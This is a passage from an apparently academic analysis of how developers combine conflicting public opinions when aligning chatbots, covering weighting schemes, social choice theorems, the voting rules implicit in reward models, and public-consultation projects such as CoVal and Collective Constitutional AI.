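Weighting countries by population counts each person equally, wherever they live. India and China would then make up more than a third of the total, so an error in either country's survey could distort the target more than leaving out dozens of small countries. Population weighting also needs data from everywhere, and the World Values Survey (WVS) leaves out most of sub-Saharan Africa. Pooling all the respondents without weighting them gives countries nearly equal weight, whether or not the researcher intended it, because the WVS asks for samples of similar size even in countries with populations as different as India's and Uruguay's.

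Weighting by use gives the most influence to the people who read the model's answers. If nine out of ten users lived in A, the target would be 35 percent agreement with the statement. A company can calculate these weights from its own records, and they are probably the fairest weights for a product that has little effect on people who don't use it. However, people who find a model foreign, or whose language it handles badly, will use it less. Their views then count for less in the next version, which may keep them away for longer. People who don't use the model but are affected by it would have no weight.

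Real countries can be as far apart as this on some questions. In the 37-country survey behind Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), 46 percent of adults in the United States said that AI will increase the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13 percent in Colombia. The average is about 30 percent if the two countries count equally and 42 percent if they are weighted by population. The question is about what people expect rather than what they value, but a developer deciding how a chatbot should discuss AI and inequality would still have to choose between such figures.

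Pew summarises its surveys with medians across countries. Singh reports in *India less worried about AI job losses than richer nations, data shows* that the median for this question was 28 percent. A median gives every country the same weight and doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest results are from the middle. The median would still have been 28 percent if 60 percent of Americans had expected a wider gap.

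Dropping people without an opinion can also change the weights. Singh reports that 35 percent of Indians were unsure how AI would affect jobs in their country. A developer that drops these people and weights each country by the number who remain would cut India's influence by about a third.

The choice of countries can matter as much as their weights. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, and the European Union was the most trusted, followed by the United States and then China. In 2026 it asked the same questions in 12 other places. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the European Union. The most trusted regulator therefore depends on which set is used to represent the world. Some people may have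 changed their minds within the year, but most of the 12 are middle-income countries, where opinions of China tend to be more favourable.

### The average of humanity as a target

Liu and colleagues suggest one target for the whole world. Since no model can match every country, they adopt the hypothesis that an ideal model would give the average human opinion distribution. They then judge how well a model matches a country by how well that average matches it:

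gap = model's score against the country − average distribution's score against the country

The model is over-aligned with a country if the gap is positive, under-aligned if it is negative, and appropriately aligned if it is zero. A later list of well-matched countries includes any with a gap of less than 0.02.

By this standard, the results in the last section show that DeepSeek-R1 was under-aligned with most countries, including Slovakia and Mongolia, which were among those it matched best. The six countries it matched best differ somewhat from one another, yet its scores against them were almost the same. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model gives a kind of cross-country average and captures little about individual countries. If so, its average must differ from the human average, because it was under-aligned with most countries.

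In the made-up example, the equal-weight average of A and B is 30, 25, 27.5 and 17.5 percent for the four options, and it scores 0.81 against each country. The first model scores 0.95 against A and 0.57 against B, so it is over-aligned with A by 0.14 and under-aligned with B by 0.24. A perfect copy of A's opinions would be even more over-aligned with A, so the term "over-aligned" is misleading for any model built for A.

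These verdicts also depend on how the countries are weighted. If A has five times B's population and the average is weighted by population, the average scores 0.94 against A. The first model's gap is then only 0.01, so it now counts as appropriately aligned with A. Liu and colleagues don't state in the main text of their paper how they weight countries, and anyone who reuses the measure should state the weights they use.

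An average of countries may also not resemble any of them. Most people in A trust their courts and most people in B don't, but the average looks like a single, deeply divided society. This average is so flat that a model can match it closely without any information about either country. The even-spread model, which gives every option 25 percent, scores 0.94 against the average of the two countries, but its scores against each country average only 0.81. Scoring a model against each country and averaging the scores is therefore safer than averaging the countries and scoring the model once.

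Averaging one question at a time also loses the connections between answers. Suppose everyone in one country is religious and opposes abortion, and everyone in another is secular and supports it. The average is an even split on both questions. A model could match it perfectly by answering each question at random, but a quarter of the time its answers would combine being religious with supporting abortion, which no one in either country does.

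These problems do limited harm when the average is only a benchmark for interpreting scores, but they become serious when a developer trains a model towards it.

### Adding up what people value

An average of opinions ignores how much people care. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for a different kind of total, a weighted sum of utilities, where a utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. He assumed that

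- each person chooses between gambles consistently, so that a gamble's value to them is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities
- society's choices between gambles are consistent in the same way
- if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

He proved that society's utility must then have the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u is a person's utility and w is that person's weight. If we add that society prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can all be positive. Roughly, the proof works because each person's utility and society's are both averages over probabilities, and the only way to build one such average out of others is to add them up. The result is powerful because the assumptions look modest, yet they leave no room for a rule that considers only the worst-off person.

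The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires comparable utilities. Suppose people in A value a blunt chatbot at 1 and a cautious one at 0, and people in B do the reverse. With equal weights, the two chatbots tie. If we multiply B's numbers by ten, they still describe the same choices, but the cautious chatbot now wins easily. A developer can't give two countries equal weight until it knows how a gain to one compares with a gain to the other. Surveys don't measure this, since a 10 on a ten-point scale may express stronger feelings in one country than in another.

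Harsanyi's argument also needs shared beliefs about what will happen. Suppose the two countries have to decide whether a chatbot may advise people how to vote. People in A value help for secular parties at 1 and help for religious parties at −2, and they are 90 percent sure that the advice would help secular parties. People in B have the reverse values and are 90 percent sure that it would help religious parties. Each side expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so everyone wants the advice. But whichever parties it helps, one country gains 1 and the other loses 2, so a planner who adds up the utilities would have to reject something that everybody wants. The gap between Americans and Colombians on inequality suggests that countries' expectations about AI differ a great deal.

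Korinek and Balwit further note that sums of utility, as economists commonly use them, count only the consequences of a choice, though many people also care about duties and rights.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

A developer without comparable utilities can still ask people to rank the options. Kenneth Arrow proved that this information isn't enough for a fully satisfactory rule. With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

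- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent collective ranking. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one voter's preferences always prevail.

The first condition can fail under majority voting. Suppose three countries with equal weight have to decide what a chatbot should do when a user asks whether abortion is wrong.

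| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | Decline to answer | Set out both sides | Give a view |
| Country 2 | Set out both sides | Give a view | Decline to answer |
| Country 3 | Give a view | Decline to answer | Set out both sides |

Countries 1 and 3 prefer declining to setting out both sides. Countries 1 and 2 prefer setting out both sides to giving a view. Countries 2 and 3 prefer giving a view to declining. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each country's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

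In a cycle, the order of the votes determines the winner, which gives a lot of power to whoever runs the vote. If the developer first puts declining against setting out both sides, declining wins but then loses to giving a view. A different order could make either of the other options win. Weighting countries by population may end the cycle, but if Country 1 has more than half of the people and they all agree, its ranking always prevails.

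Majority voting doesn't produce cycles when the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. Questions about how far to trust the courts probably fit this pattern. The abortion example doesn't, because people in Country 3 prefer both extremes to the middle.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out Harsanyi's weighted sum. But computing that sum requires comparing how much different people care, and rankings don't contain that information.

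### The voting rule inside preference training

Few developers hold votes between countries, but most of them combine conflicting judgments when they train a reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. In the standard method, annotators choose the better of two answers, and the developer fits a score r to every answer so that

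share who prefer Y to Z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(Y) − r(Z)))

as nearly as possible. This is the Bradley-Terry model. It suits annotators who agree about what is good and sometimes slip. When groups of annotators really disagree, a single score for each answer has to be a compromise between them.

Under some conditions, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count would. In this eighteenth-century voting rule, each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it, and the answer with the most points wins.

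Suppose a user asks whether the courts can be trusted. Answer X defends the courts, Y sets out the evidence on both sides, and Z criticises them. Among the annotators, 55 percent rank the answers X, Y, Z and 45 percent rank them Y, Z, X.

| Points per 100 annotators | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 55 percent | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| From the 45 percent | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 145 | 45 |

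X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45 in direct votes. But Y beats X in the Borda count by 145 points to 110, and a reward model also ranks Y first.

The theorem holds for one prompt at a time, if

- the developer has so many judgments that it knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer
- the reward model can give every answer any score, whatever scores the others have
- both answers in a comparison come at random from the same pool
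- the best-fitting scores are finite, which they wouldn't be if, say, one answer beat all the others unanimously.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order.

In the example, the best-fitting reward model scores Y 0.53 above X, and Z 0.99 below X. These scores predict that 63 percent of people will prefer Y to X, but only 45 percent do. The model gets this comparison wrong because Y's score also has to account for everyone preferring Y to Z.

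The next stage of training can magnify the difference. In the idealised case, it gives each answer a probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is how strongly the developer trains towards high scores. If the model started out giving the three answers equally often, β = 1 would make it give Y 55 percent of the time and X 33 percent. With β = 5, it would give Y 93 percent of the time and X 7 percent, although most people prefer X.

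One can defend this outcome because nobody puts Y last, while 45 percent of people put X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda gives higher scores to broadly acceptable answers than to divisive ones. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Many developers use a different rule without saying so. For each pair of answers, they keep the majority's choice and discard the minority's as noise before they fit any scores. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers a majority prefers them to. X beats two answers, Y beats one and Z beats none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner to X.

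Real reward models only approximate these conditions. They can't score each answer independently, because they score answers by shared features, so raising one answer's score also raises the scores of similar answers. Ge and colleagues proved that, as a result, reward models that add up fixed features of an answer can break even the weakest requirement of a voting rule: they can score an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more complex models. The proofs don't establish how often this happens.

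### Paraphrases that change the winner

The Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool. In the example, Y comes first only because it beats Z so heavily. If Z makes up less than a tenth of the pool, X wins instead. Whether X or Y wins therefore depends on how often the developer samples Z, which nobody ranks first. This violates Arrow's third condition.

Suppose the developer adds nine paraphrases of Y, and people don't mind which version they get. X now beats 11 other answers by 55 to 45, which gives it 605 points. Each version of Y gets 45 points against X, 100 against Z and 50 against each of the nine other versions, or 595 in total. Adding the paraphrases has made X the winner, though no annotator has changed their mind.

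Voting theorists have long known about this problem, but it is probably worse for language models than for elections. Elections rarely have many near-identical candidates, while a model asked for several answers to one prompt often writes the same answer in different words. The number of versions depends on how the model tends to write and has little to do with what people want.

Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten versions of Y then share the weight one version would have had. If the regions around X, Y and Z are equally large, Y wins again, and adding more paraphrases changes almost nothing. This guarantee holds if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. But the developer has to choose how to measure similarity.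 Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by one measure and far apart by another, so this choice can also affect which answer wins.

### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect record of which answers people prefer doesn't show how much they prefer them. If we ignore Z, people's utilities for X and Y could be either of the two sets below. In both, 55 percent of people prefer X.

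| | The 55 percent: X, Y | The 45 percent: X, Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Mild minority | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell whether the majority's preference or the minority's is mild. Choosing X gives people less than half the welfare that Y would if the majority's preference is mild, and choosing Y gives them about a third of the welfare that X would if the minority's is mild.

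Social choice theorists call this kind of loss "distortion". A rule's distortion is the welfare of the best possible choice divided by the welfare of the rule's choice, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A rule with a distortion of 3 could deliver as little as a third of the best possible welfare.

People's inconsistency helps a little, because someone who barely prefers X will choose it only slightly more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues worked out how much this helps when utilities run from 0 to 1 and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a number η for how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At η = 20, someone who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 88 percent of the time. For large η, the worst-case distortion of the standard method is at least about η and could grow as fast as η². If each annotator makes only one comparison, no rule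 can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It skips the scores and trains the model to give answers that no other model's answers would beat on average. If one answer beats every other by majority, the model always gives that answer. If there is a cycle, as with the three countries and abortion, the model gives each option a third of the time. This treats the countries evenly, but users who ask the same question will get different responses, which some will reasonably find odd.

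These bounds describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. A rule with the best possible bound can still choose badly in a particular case. Nash learning picks X in the example, which is the wrong choice if the majority's preference is mild.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could try to raise the lowest score instead of the average one. Korinek and Balwit describe the equivalent for utilities, a Rawlsian welfare function, which measures a society's welfare by that of its worst-off member. In the example of A and B, the first model's lowest score is 0.57. The best possible lowest score is 0.81, which the equal-weight average of the two countries achieves. Population doesn't affect this rule, so a small country can't lose out because of its size.

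Protecting the worst-off country can lower scores a lot for everyone else. Suppose A has 99 million people and B has one million. A copy of A's opinions would score 1 for people in A and 0.62 for people in B. Protecting B gives everyone a score of 0.81, so 99 people lose 0.19 for each person who gains 0.19.

The rule also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Splitting B by region or religion would probably reveal a group with a lower score than B as a whole, and splitting that group might reveal one with an even lower score. Small groups' scores are noisy, so the lowest score may come from an unlucky sample. A low score also doesn't show that a group is badly off in other ways, since a model may match a rich sect with unusual beliefs worse than it matches any poor country.

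A milder version, which economists call Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. For two people, the utilities add up to 4 for both answers, but the product is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so the method chooses the answer that moderately pleases everyone.

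Such rules need better data than most annotation provides. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may love what the other half hate. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. A second can help, because people with strong views will tend to answer in a related way both times, while indifferent people's answers will vary at random. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough under fairly mild conditions. With this method, the developer must record who made each judgment, and each annotator must do more work. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

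### Acting only where people agree

Korinek and Balwit propose a less ambitious aim. If people agree that one option is better than two others but disagree about how to rank those two, the AI system should follow the preferences they share. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict a preference that society generally shares. In the courts example, everyone prefers Y to Z, so the chatbot should never give Z when it could give Y, but it may choose either X or Y.

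This rule avoids imposing a contested ranking on anyone, but it leaves much undecided. On abortion, the three countries don't agree about any pair of options, so the rule gives no guidance. Korinek and Balwit note that larger groups generally agree on less, which makes the approach weakest for a chatbot with users worldwide. The chatbot still has to respond somehow, and declining to answer is one of the disputed options. Sometimes people may be content to let the developer decide, as they are with the design of most products. On other questions any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit leave those to AI governance. Until some institution settles them, the developer decides the most divisive questions according to its own preference.

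Requiring nearly everyone to agree, instead of everyone, gives more guidance. With three options, any threshold above two thirds also makes cycles impossible. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds. But a threshold of 95 percent of the world's people would let the rest of the world overrule every American, since the United States has about 4 percent of the population. If each country had to reach the threshold separately, a single country could block agreement.

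### Choosing the rule in the open

No rule has every desirable property, but a developer can decide which properties matter most and publish that decision. Halpern and colleagues see the main use of social choice theory for AI as showing which assumptions a training method already contains and what a different method would change. The rules in this section give different results for the same two examples.

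| Rule | 55 to 45 on the courts | Three countries on abortion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard reward model) | Y | Three-way tie | Depends on which other answers are in the pool |
| Copeland (majority labels) | X | Three-way tie | Ignores the size of majorities |
| Nash learning | X | Each option a third of the time | Can give 45 percent of people their last choice every time |
| Best worst ranking | Y | Three-way tie | Ignores how many people are in each group |
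| Only unanimous preferences | X or Y, but not Z | No guidance | Leaves hard cases to the developer |

Openness also has a drawback, because people who know how their views compare with everyone else's can work out which rule favours them. In the courts example, the majority will argue for Copeland and the minority for Borda, so a dispute about answers can become a dispute about axioms, which fewer people understand. A developer can reduce this problem by fixing the rule and the weights before collecting any judgments, though it can't leave that choice to a vote.

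Publishing results under several rules and weightings is easier than agreeing on one. If Y wins under all of them, the choice among them hardly matters. If the winner changes, as it does here, readers know that the outcome depended on the developer's decision as well as on public opinion. The developer also needs to test the finished model, because a reward model can satisfy an axiom that the model trained on it violates.

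## Using public input to set a model's behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and used the answers to revise written rules or train a model. These consultations avoid one weakness of match scores, because people judge what a chatbot does instead of stating their own opinions on God or the courts. But the developers chose the people, the questions and the way to combine the answers, and OpenAI's staff also decided which of the public's requests to accept.

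### OpenAI's study of 2025

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which excludes most people in Mexico or Japan.

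Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. Without having read the Spec, they ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different views of what makes a good answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. The figure therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rules leave room for interpretation. For example, different readings of the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to quite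 different rankings.

The ranker had also been trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. OpenAI could check this by running the ranker without the Spec, or with a very different one. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the figure would be poor evidence that people like the Spec's rules.

The figure also doesn't describe what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind changes to the rules, teach conflicting habits or fail to cover unusual situations. A person could therefore agree with every rule in the Spec and still dislike ChatGPT's answers.

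Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the prompts, and including more on these subjects would probably have lowered the average agreement.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people wanted a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs that a user was suicidal, a preference the automated method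 missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not show the final versions to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised them as their own.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, the old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the traits of a particular person or group. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows content written for an unspecified or broad audience under the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The new wording is clearer, but it probably changed little, because the February 2025 version already gave a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of an acceptable answer.

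The October version also has a new example in which the model writes a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. This fits the disagreement over pseudoscience, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for adding it.

OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had substantial support. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised persuasion on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already favoured this in principle but postponed it, saying it needed more research and product work to do it responsibly. The October version still ruled out tailored persuasion and allowed erotica only in contexts such as art or science.

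The refusals may well have been right. A participant ranking four versions of a letter to one neighbour is not thinking about a campaign that sends a million such letters, and the voters who would receive them had no say. OpenAI notes that its participants judged each prompt in isolation and did not, for instance, weigh erotica against the safety of children. OpenAI's usage rules (*Political campaigning restrictions*) also forbid campaigns to distribute individualised messages, even if a person reviews them first.

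Still, OpenAI made the wording changes the public wanted but did not adopt the two requests that would have lifted a restriction. It had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority, and users can't override either of the rules that those requests concerned. Anyone at the company can comment on the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The participants advised them but had no vote. They would have had more influence if OpenAI had promised in advance to adopt any proposal with, say, 70 percent support unless it published a reason for refusing.

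### CoVal and the reasons behind the rankings

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the reasons OpenAI's participants gave. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each person rated six ready-made criteria, such as "present arguments for and against", from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). People could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

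The full version of the dataset keeps all of these, including contradictory ones. To score an answer, the researchers add up a weight for each criterion that it meets, then divide by the highest total possible for that prompt:

weight = average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it)

A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average has a weight of 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10, so a single participant's strong wish can count for nearly as much as the milder wish of 16 others.

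The short version, CoVal-core, has at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewords every criterion so that its average rating is positive, merges duplicates and selects the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. This favours dominant views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 16 people rate two criteria for an answer about homosexuality:

| | 12 people | 4 people | Average |
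|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm same-sex relationships | 8 | −10 | 3.5 |
| Help explain a traditional religious view | −4 | 10 | −0.5 |

The first criterion could enter the short version even though a quarter of the group strongly opposes it. The second would become an instruction not to help explain the religious view, with a rating of 0.5, and would then probably be left out. The short version would not show what the four people wanted.

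The choice of participants may have affected the criteria for one real prompt, in which a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Two of the four core criteria are that the answer should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and that it should not express personal opinions. Many people would endorse the first, but participants recruited mainly in Pakistan or Nigeria would probably have chosen a different criterion.

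The short version can also drop both sides of a dispute. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither wish is in the core, which consists of a neutral tone, factual advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new participants, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When one answer scored higher than another, a participant preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking better. The full version put 75 percent of the pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the short version 76 percent.

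Disagreement among people can explain much of the difference between the two results. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the crowd's favourite in every pair. A score that matches the crowd's favourite in three quarters of the pairs would then predict an individual's choice 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the time. Even a score that always matched it would mispredict 30 percent of individual choices.

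Shortening the list may lose something important even though the two versions had nearly equal results. The researchers built the crowd's ranking by averaging each answer's position, much as the Borda count does, so the minority's preferences were already lost in the average. Calculating how often each version is right about particular groups, such as religious participants or Kenyans, could detect such a loss.

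The 0.75 figure also comes from a fairly easy test. Each prompt had three answers: the crowd's earlier favourite, a general rewrite of it, and a rewrite guided by the scoring criteria. On the four original answers, which varied more, the full version agreed with the crowd on 0.61 of pairs and the short version on 0.58. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare.

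They also used the criteria to score OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 met more than half of them on average, and the versions that reason before answering did better than the chat versions. But a higher score isn't always an improvement, because a model trained to maximise it might give long answers that meet every criterion and reproduce the prejudices of about 1,000 participants.

### A constitution written by Americans

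Two years earlier, researchers at the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by training a model on rules that the public had written. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given unusable responses in a pilot.

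Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and suggestions that training on principles could not achieve, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.

A program sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus":

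GAC = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose group 1 contains 90 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of group 1 and half of group 2 support a statement, it has about 90 percent support overall, but its GAC is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports has less support overall but a GAC of 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule. This prevents a large group from imposing a rule that a small one dislikes, which it could do under simple voting or in CoVal's short version.

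The formula would need changing for a worldwide consultation. With ten groups, a statement that 90 percent of every group supports has a GAC of only 0.35. The researchers also chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, rather than to reflect what the public wanted.

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its rules described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, religion and disability.

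The public's model was also slightly worse at matching the public's opinions. On the questions Santurkar and colleagues had used, its scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined more often to give a political opinion, which fits its rules about impartiality. It was more forthcoming on matters of evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

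A developer judging the two models by their match scores would have preferred the one built on Anthropic's constitution. This is some of the clearest evidence that people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions.

### Whose feedback, and on which answers

Two other projects collected data that any developer can use. Kirk and colleagues published *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in 2024. Zhang, Milli and colleagues published the Community Alignment dataset, from a project led by Meta, in 2025 with their paper *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*.

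| Project | People | What they did | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 adults in the United States | Wrote principles and voted on them | A constitution and an experimental model |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Talked with 21 models and rated their answers | About 8,000 conversations, linked to a survey of each person |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Compared answers, in several languages | Nearly 200,000 comparisons |
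| OpenAI and CoVal | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and rated criteria | Revised wording in the Model Spec, and the criteria |

PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, though Kirk and colleagues asked them to raise their values or a controversial subject in some conversations. The researchers found that the models' ranking depended on who rated them, so a company that tests models only on users in one country could easily pick one that people elsewhere like less. However, nearly all of the conversations were in English.

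For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed about 15,000 people, chosen to represent the same five countries, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This undermines the usual way of collecting feedback, because if all the answers are secular and individualistic, an annotator who wants something else can't show it by choosing one. Sampling more answers from the same model barely helps, since its answers tend to be alike. The researchers instead prompted a model to write a set of answers that deliberately differed in their values, which made people's preferences much easier to learn. OpenAI's study handled the problem in a similar way.

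Consulting the public also has limits that better answers don't remove. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams OpenAI funded to test ways of consulting the public. Many teams found that opinion changed often, even from day to day, so a single survey can be out of date before the developer has trained the model. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Another team repeatedly encountered a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced a result they strongly opposed every time.

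### Answers that show several views

A developer can avoid choosing between opposed groups by having the model describe what each group thinks, but it is hard to know whether the description is fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a test called maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer represents their own view fairly, even if it also includes other views. They then choose the answer with the highest level of approval that every side can reach at once.

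Suppose 90 percent of people who favour legal abortion approve of one draft answer, but only 40 percent of those who oppose legal abortion do. A second draft has 70 percent approval on both sides. The second is better by this test because its lowest approval on either side is 70 percent, compared with 40 percent for the first. This would be true even if one side were ten times larger than the other. To approve of the same answer, people only have to recognise their own view in it, which is much easier than agreeing about abortion.

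The test does not specify which groups count as sides. If people who think the moon landing was faked count as a side, the best answer would have to present their view in a way they consider fair, which might mislead everyone else. The test works best for disputes about values and needs a separate rule for questions of evidence.

Answers that include many views can also become long. Many of CoVal's full lists contain more criteria than any readable answer could meet. One team in OpenAI's grant programme used mathematical theory to select a few statements that together represent the range of opinion, which could help keep answers short. But a model sometimes has to choose a single action, such as whether to remove a comment from a forum, and then it can't follow conflicting views.

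### Steering by country and by language

Another possibility is for the model to give different answers in different places. The evidence on whether this works appears contradictory.

Durmus and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the Anthropic model described in the first section. When they asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model's answers moved towards that country's, but some seemed to reflect stereotypes rather than an understanding of the culture. When they instead translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not necessarily become closest to those of speakers of those languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu reported much more success with changing the language in 2025. Switching the prompt to the language of a country's World Values Survey questionnaire brought the answers closer to that country's in more than 82 percent of 240 cases.

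The two teams applied different standards, so their findings could both be true of the same model. Suppose a model asked questions in English scores 0.80 for similarity to opinion in the United States and 0.70 for Turkey, and its score for Turkey rises to 0.75 when the questions are in Turkish. Liu and colleagues would count this as a success because the match improved, but it would fall short of Durmus and colleagues' standard because the model is still closer to Americans.

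The models and prompts also differed. Most of the earlier model's training text was in English, while several of the later models were trained on more text in other languages. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to each option, whereas Liu and colleagues asked models to state percentages based on how "humans may respond". Writing this request in Turkish may well lead a model to estimate how Turkish people would respond. In that case, the language improved the model's estimate of a population's opinions, which doesn't establish that the model gives Turkish users different advice.

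The 82 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. If language made no difference, about 120 of the 240 cases would have improved, but at least 197 did. However, the cases are not independent, since they share models and questions, and the count includes tiny improvements as well as large ones. Some scores could also improve without any knowledge of the country. For example, a model that is less certain in Burmese may spread its percentages more evenly, which can raise its score for Myanmar.

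Steering can also change a model's answers without making them accurate, as happened when Vida and colleagues switched the language of the Moral Machine dilemmas. Wedgwood and colleagues' least successful prompts only stated where the user came from. Real users' messages are most like these prompts, so real users may benefit less from steering than the studies suggest.

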